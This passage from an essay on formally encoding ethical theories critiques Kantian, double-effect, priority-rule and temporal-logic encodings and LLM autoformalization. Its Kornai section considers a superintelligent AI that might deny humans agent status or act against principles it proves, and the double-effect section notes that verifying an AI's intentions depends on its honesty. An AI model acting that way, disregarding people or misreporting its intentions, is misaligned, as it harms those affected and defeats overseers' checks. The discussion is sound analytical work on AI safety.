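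Leaving out circumstances also makes some maxims harder to describe accurately. Singh discusses a criticism of Kant about a man who plans to marry another man so that they can share their lives. If the only circumstance in his maxim is that he is a man, the maxim seems to fail, because sexual reproduction would stop if all men did the same. Kantians often reply that the real circumstance is that he loves the other man, which lets the maxim pass. The two descriptions differ only in their circumstances. Choosing the second requires knowing that people usually marry for love, and neither encoding includes that knowledge.

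### The same innocent case in three encodings

A comparison should include an act that Kant would obviously permit. Here is how the three encodings, before any repairs, treat two ways of getting money, making a false promise and doing honest work for an employer.

| | Lindner and Bentzen | Singh | Olson |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | forbidden | forbidden if the maxim is well-formed | forbidden |
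| Honest work | permitted if the worker also aims to benefit the employer | forbidden if the maxim is well-formed | forbidden if the facts include that the worker doesn't have the money yet |

The three encodings differ more than the false promise example suggests. The honest work example shows that one of them implies a demanding view of employment and that the other two have faults.

On the practical reading, lying is wrong because it stops working once everybody does it. Singh's proof about deception doesn't use the assumption that trust would disappear, and Olson's doesn't need everybody else to adopt the maxim. In a faithful encoding of this reading, removing either premise should block the proof that the false promise is wrong, but neither encoding meets this condition.

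## Applying encoded principles to actual situations

Even if somebody repaired one of the Kantian encodings so that its proofs used the right premises, they would still have to describe an actual case in its vocabulary before applying it. Singh imagines an "ethics engine" with three parts: a parser that turns a situation into a maxim, the encoded moral test, and a second parser that turns the verdict into an instruction. Singh built the test and left the first parser as an open problem.

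### Describing the case

Singh's example is a drone that could bomb a weapons factory, although shrapnel would probably hit civilians in the hospital next door. The parser might produce a maxim with these parts:

- Circumstances: I am at war.
- Act: I bomb a factory next to a hospital.
- Goal: The war ends soon.

The encoding already leaves out the probability of hitting civilians, because a maxim cannot represent it. It still includes the hospital, but the hospital may not affect the verdict. On the practical reading, a maxim fails only if it stops achieving its goal once everybody adopts it. Somebody therefore has to supply background facts about whether wars would still end sooner if every army bombed such factories. They might, or armies might move their factories underground. Either way, the number of patients who die makes no difference unless another background fact connects their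 deaths with the length of the war.

Lindner and Bentzen's definitions raise a different problem. On the narrower definition, the drone doesn't treat the patients as a means, because their injuries don't help to end the war, but on the wider one it does, because the bombing directly affects them. An encoder who chooses between these definitions with the trolley problem in mind therefore also determines whether bombing the hospital counts as treating its patients as a means.

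Singh suggests finding the relevant circumstances with rules for "moral closeness" or a machine-learning system that learns maxims. Much of the moral judgment would then happen in the learned parser. Singh criticises Delphi, a system trained on people's moral decisions, because nobody can work out the reasons for its answers. An early version of Delphi told users to commit genocide if it made everybody happy. Nobody could explain why a learned parser selected a particular maxim, even if they could use Isabelle to explain why that maxim is wrong.

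### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers use the doctrine of double effect for cases like bombing the factory. Roughly, the doctrine allows an act with a bad side effect if the agent doesn't intend the bad effect or use it as a means, and the good effect is large enough. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) encodes it in a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The table compares the paper's informal conditions with the formal ones.

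| Informal condition | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden. | As printed, there is no proof that the act is *not* forbidden. |
| Its net utility is above a threshold. | There is a proof of this, up to a chosen time horizon. |
| The agent intends only the good effects. | There is a proof that the agent intends at least one of them. |
| The agent does not intend the bad effects. | There is no proof that the agent intends any of them. |
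| The bad effects are not a means to the good ones. | There is a proof of this. |
| If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act. | Left for future work |

The encoding was tested on two trolley cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first case, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, so saving two people by an act that kills one gives a net gain of 1, above the threshold of 0.5. The program permits switching but not pushing, because only pushing uses the person's death as a means of saving the two.

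To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program removes everybody and everything involved in the bad effect from its description of the case. If it can then prove that the good effect doesn't happen, the bad effect was a means. Switching the trolley to another track would still save the two people if nobody were on that track, so the harm to the person there is not a means. Pushing someone into the trolley's path does use harm as a means, because nothing else would stop the trolley.

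To test whether one effect is a means to another, this definition removes the people involved from the description of the situation, when it should remove only what happens to them. Suppose Ann sends a diver, Carl, into a flooded cave. He gets two people out, and then a falling rock kills him. His death did nothing to save them, but removing Carl from the description also removes the rescue. His death therefore counts as a means to their survival, and the encoding rejects Ann's decision. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and point out that it is also unintuitive when the two effects involve the same objects.

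Two of the printed formulas don't match their explanations. The condition about prohibition has one negation too many, so a provably forbidden act would satisfy it and a provably permitted one would not. This error makes no difference in the trolley cases if the description leaves open whether switching or pushing is forbidden, because then neither act can be proved forbidden or permitted. The formula for "means" reverses which parts of the description to keep and which to delete. The reported verdicts fit the explanation of "means", so the program probably uses the intended version, but anyone who copied the printed formulas into a proof assistant would get a different doctrine.

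### Where the intentions come from

The doctrine of double effect depends on intentions, which other people can't usually observe. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although the two behave identically.

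They conclude that a system must expose its intentions and prohibitions before anyone can verify it. Knowing its utility function isn't enough, since an agent may value winning a million dollars without intending to win, because it thinks it has no chance. A planner with an explicit goal meets this requirement easily, but a system that only takes in observations and produces actions doesn't. Such a system could describe its intentions in words, but the verification would then depend on its honesty.

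In the trolley cases, the modellers supplied the answer by writing into the description that the agent ought to save the two people and believes this. From that, their logic derives that the agent intends to save them. The condition on bad intentions is even easier to meet, since it requires only that nothing in the description proves one. For example, a car that likes killing dogs would meet it if nobody had recorded that fact.

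### Getting an answer in time

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report these times:

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating what happens without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating what happens with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking whether the bad effect is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking prohibitions and intentions for both cases took another 0.57 seconds, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. Faster computers would help, but the cases were tiny and people had already translated them by hand. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller name real-time reasoning with incomplete and inconsistent information as one of the field's biggest challenges.

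The logic is also undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a statement follows from the description. If a proof exists, a thorough search will eventually find it. But the condition on bad intentions requires that no proof exist, and no search can confirm this in every case. In practice, the program has to stop at a time limit and assume that there is no proof. With a longer limit, it might find one and reject an act it had previously approved.

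An encoder could require a proof that an act is permissible before the system performs it, so that the system does nothing if time runs out. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a drone about to drop a bomb, but a bad one for a car that has to brake. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope to save time with a library of common proof patterns, and note that people manage to verify software even though that also involves undecidable problems. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches an algorithm for automating part of the same logic. Researchers have also used this logic to model virtue ethics and weakness of will.

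### Conflicts and exceptions

A much simpler language avoids the problem of time. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes using explicit ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, both to generate training examples and to choose actions. Its demonstration program, written in C, describes each action with a list of true-or-false statements, such as "endangers human life" and "is a deliberate lie". Each property has a priority: 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 70 for respecting autonomy, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy.

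To compare two actions, the program counts how many properties each one violates at the highest priority level. It moves down a level at a time until the counts differ, then selects the action with fewer violations. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth endangers life and lying doesn't, so the program selects the lie. It needs no exception for attackers, and it still records that lying violated truthfulness. If the counts are equal at every level, the program reports that its ethical model doesn't settle the case.

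The trolley problem shows a limit of this simplicity, because the result depends on how someone has defined "endangers human life" before the program runs. If the statement applies to every option that leads to a death, then switching and doing nothing both violate it. The program doesn't count victims, so it can't rank one death as better than two. If the statement applies only to acts that create a new danger, then only switching violates it, so the program selects doing nothing and the two people die.

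Drechsler and Plump also allow hard rules. An action that breaks a hard rule is excluded whenever some alternative breaks none. Their example is non-discrimination, which rightly prevents the program from discriminating to avoid a minor inconvenience. But a hard rule also outranks the protection of life, so the program would let a person die if the only way to save them used a discriminatory criterion. They present the ranking as an illustration, and it is easy to change. Testing it on a serious emergency as well as a minor inconvenience would show why someone might want to change it.

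Priorities can also depend on the case. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), describes a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It has two default rules, which apply unless overridden: rescue anybody who is drowning, and don't push anybody off the bridge. Dargasz suggests that the robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it ranks rescue higher and so pushes one person into the water to reach another. If the pushed person then drowns, the double effect encoding doesn't permit the push, because saving one life and losing another has a net utility of zero. The push is easier to defend if the robot can pull both people out, but a fixed ranking of the two rules can't express this difference.

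### Verifying a system over time

Many requirements concern the order of events. For example, consent must come before data use, and deletion must come after it. Temporal logics express this with operators such as "always" and "next", and deontic temporal logics combine these operators with obligation. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses such a logic for a study that looks for signs of mental illness in financial data. The researchers identified ethical issues from an ethics review, a data protection assessment, earlier literature and the EU AI Act, then wrote machine-checkable requirements for data collection and modelling.

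A small difference in notation can change what a formula requires. Drechsler and Plump want a system that detects a threat to life to help within a certain number of steps. Their illustrative formula uses `next_a[1..2]`. In the Property Specification Language, a standard notation for checking hardware designs, this operator requires help at *every* step in the range. The operator for "at least one step" is `next_e`. A system that called an ambulance once, at the second step, would satisfy the English requirement but violate the formula.

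Drechsler and Plump also describe work by Priya and Rao (2025), who used a deontic temporal logic and automated theorem proving to specify and verify properties such as fairness and explainability. One of their test cases was COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A proof that such a system is always fair depends heavily on the definition of "fair". Here is an invented example with two groups of defendants:

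| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants the software labels high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk defendants who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those who don't reoffend whom the software labels high-risk | 20% | 5% |

The software is fair if fairness means that a high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, but very unfair to group A if it means that people who won't reoffend are equally likely to avoid the label in both groups. A theorem prover can verify that the software meets the first definition and fails the second, but it can't determine which definition the law or an ethical theory requires.

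### Kornai's proposal for bounding AI

*Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) proposes a more ambitious use for an encoded principle. Kornai wanted a guarantee that a general AI, which might be far more intelligent than people, will not threaten humanity. The guarantee should hold whatever the AI values, just as a mathematical theorem does. For example, no AI can construct a group (a kind of algebraic structure) with 18 elements but no subgroup of 9, because a theorem rules it out. Kornai hoped that a formal proof of Gewirth's principle would bind every AI that acts on purposes and reasons about them. The principle would require the AI to respect people's freedom and well-being, though it wouldn't tell the AI what to do in every situation.

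The comparison with mathematics fails because the group can't exist without the subgroup, whereas people can interfere with somebody's freedom. The logic of the Gewirth encoding guarantees that such interference is possible, since something can be an ideal obligation only if it is false in some possible alternative. If it's a theorem that Ann has a right to freedom, then it's also a theorem that somebody could violate that right. Kornai needs at least three further assumptions to get from the theorem to a prediction about an AI's behaviour.

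The AI has to recognise humans as agents. Kornai notes that people easily deny this status to others, treating goldfish as automata and declaring their enemies subhuman. An AI might do the same to us. Kornai suggests that humans could earn recognition by treating each other better, or that engineers could build the ability to recognise agents so deeply into an AI that it can't be removed. Kornai also suggests that somebody could prove that every agent ought to have this ability, but doesn't know what to base such a proof on.

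An AI also has to reason consistently and act on its conclusions. People often do neither. For example, they eat another slice of cheesecake when they know they shouldn't. Kornai accepts that contradicting oneself causes only "relatively mild" pain, and looks for stronger enforcement in competition between AIs. Kornai hopes for a theorem that any system of logic that can prove more than a certain basic system must also prove Gewirth's principle. The most capable AIs would then accept the principle and restrain the others. But an AI can prove that it ought to do something without doing it, so the theorem wouldn't show that the most capable AIs obey the principle. An AI that broke the principle while others obeyed it might even have an advantage.

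Kornai is right to worry about errors in the logic, and estimates that safety requires at most one error in $10^{64}$ logical operations. By comparison, three well-known errors among at most three million papers in mathematics and physics suggest that at least one paper in a million contains an error. Proof assistants are a good remedy for faulty steps, but the fault in the published Gewirth encoding was in a postulate, so checking the steps wouldn't reveal it.

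The encoding also leaves the meaning of the principle open. When people disagree about what "freedom" or "well-being" covers, Kornai advises checking which meaning the formal argument supports. The encoded argument supports very many. The symbol for freedom and well-being has to stand for something that people could have or lack and that they "need" for every purpose, but both the symbol and "need" are primitive, undefined terms. An AI could read the symbol as "has electricity", accept every axiom, and leave people without food.

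In 2023, Kornai and colleagues proposed developing such systems in a closed environment where the systems can act only by using theorem provers. They would work through increasingly difficult tasks, from understanding formulas and solving word problems to proving theorems, and finally to moral reasoning. That last stage needs the same kind of parser as Singh's drone, to turn a described case into a problem in deontic logic. Kornai and colleagues consider this translation challenging, but they credit Steen and Fuenmayor (2022) with a significant step towards standardising its output.

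### The particularist objection

Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, doubt that morality consists of principles. They argue that a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. The pleasure an act gives people is usually a reason to do it, but the crowd's pleasure makes a public execution worse. If every feature can vary in this way, no finite list of principles will give the right answer in every new case, however carefully somebody encodes it.

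Default rules answer part of this objection. In Dargasz's design, the robot learns its rules from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people the robot affects. If the robot ignores a drowning person and continues its delivery, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds a rule. An encoder could similarly handle the execution by adding a more specific rule about pleasure in other people's suffering that overrides the general one. A particularist will reply that there may be no end to these corrections, and that the robot has to make each mistake before it can learn from it.

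A better reply is to restrict what the encoding covers. A hospital robot that hands out medicine encounters far fewer kinds of situation than a person does. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, recommend working with ethicists, lawyers and the people who benefit from the system to write rules for a particular domain. Their rules allow degrees, so a risk can be partly "high" and partly "medium". They also translate the rules into a kind of graph that software can search for missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. These searches are useful, but a complete and consistent set of rules can still be morally wrong.

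Particularism is a serious objection to letting an encoded theory decide cases that nobody has examined. People can still encode a theory in order to study it. If Gewirth's argument has a hidden premise, for example, the encoding can reveal it whether or not any moral principle is true.

### Disagreement about ethical theories

People also disagree about which theory to encode. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller expect no consensus soon on the principles that should govern intelligent machines. Combining theories does not easily resolve the disagreement because, as Dyoub and Lisi point out, the theories often give different answers to the same dilemma.

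One reply is that an encoding makes the disagreement explicit. Drechsler and Plump expect two institutions to run the same program with different priorities, so that anybody can see where they differ. Kornai and colleagues similarly suggest proving moral conclusions relative to a ranking of principles, as mathematicians prove theorems relative to axioms. They give the abortion debate as an example of a dispute about which of two principles ranks higher. But the two sides also disagree about whether a fetus is a person, and changing the ranking won't settle that because it is a question about how to describe the case.

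Another reply is to encode something that supporters of many theories accept. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend the doctrine of double effect this way, citing an experiment by Hauser and colleagues in which people's choices followed the doctrine whatever their ethical views and background. This is a good reason to expect people to find a machine's verdicts familiar, but it's weaker evidence that the verdicts are right. People who agree about two trolley cases may also still disagree about many cases involving drones.

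### Translation by language models

Language models can now write the formal statements as well as the proofs, so someone has to check that the formulas mean what the original text meant. *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on translating tax law, warns that a program can run correctly and still encode a different rule from the statute.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between acceptance by Lean and faithfulness to the original meaning for mathematical statements translated into Lean. A translation passed only if Lean accepted it and two language models from different companies agreed that it was faithful. Letting the translating system see Lean's error messages produced most of the gain in translations that Lean accepted, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the faithfulness check.

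Newer models are much better at translation. When GPT-5.2 acted as the judge, it accepted 21% of its own single-attempt translations, but 83% of those by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A review of 54 rejected translations by the two newer models found translation errors in only four. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes, so judging errors can now be a bigger problem than translation errors.

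Mathematicians usually agree on what a statement means, which makes these results an optimistic guide to ethics. Statutes are closer. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a method on rules from the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
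2. It translates the formula back into English.
3. It translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

To check a rule that a model has translated into a formula, the system translates the formula back into English, turns that English into a second formula, and tests whether the two formulas match. If they don't, it tries to find the faulty step and repair it. With the full repair system, the rules that still failed the check had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed, according to an automatic comparison of the texts. The check is therefore informative, but it can miss a mistake in the first translation. Suppose the model translates "nobody may interfere with Ben's walk" as "it ought to be possible for Ben to walk". The English version of this formula leads back to the same formula, so the check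 passes, even though the rule would now require somebody to clear away a landslide in Ben's path and the original only forbids interference.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates language models' answers to moral questions into modal logic to look for conflicts. One question is about telling the truth to a mother with late-stage dementia. Two formulas could conflict because the answers conflict or because the translation is wrong, so someone has to compare the formulas with the original answers.

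In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model extracts dilemmas from a text and writes the competing duties as constraints for a solver. Its instructions are to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, for example by asserting a statement for one duty and its negation for the other. If the solver finds a conflict, this may show only that the model followed its instructions. The constraints also leave out the "ought". A duty to tell the truth becomes the assertion that someone tells the truth, so a description in which that person lies contradicts the duty instead of violating it. This is a cruder version of the problem that led logicians from standard deontic logic to conditional obligations.

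Vernie and Grabmair's *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) has a more promising method for ethics, because it doesn't assume that there is one correct translation. They asked nine language models to formalize ten provisions of EU law. For each pair of formalizations of the same provision, a solver listed the cases on which the two gave different verdicts. The researchers then turned selected cases into short factual stories for a legal expert to judge. Formalizations with a similar structure didn't reliably give similar verdicts, so comparing the formulas by eye would have been a poor test. Some of the disagreements matched controversies among legal commentators.

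An encoder could use the same method to compare rival definitions of interference. Given "the walk is impossible" and "somebody makes the walk impossible", the solver would find a case like the landslide, which only the first definition counts as interference. The theorist could then judge the case without reading either formula.
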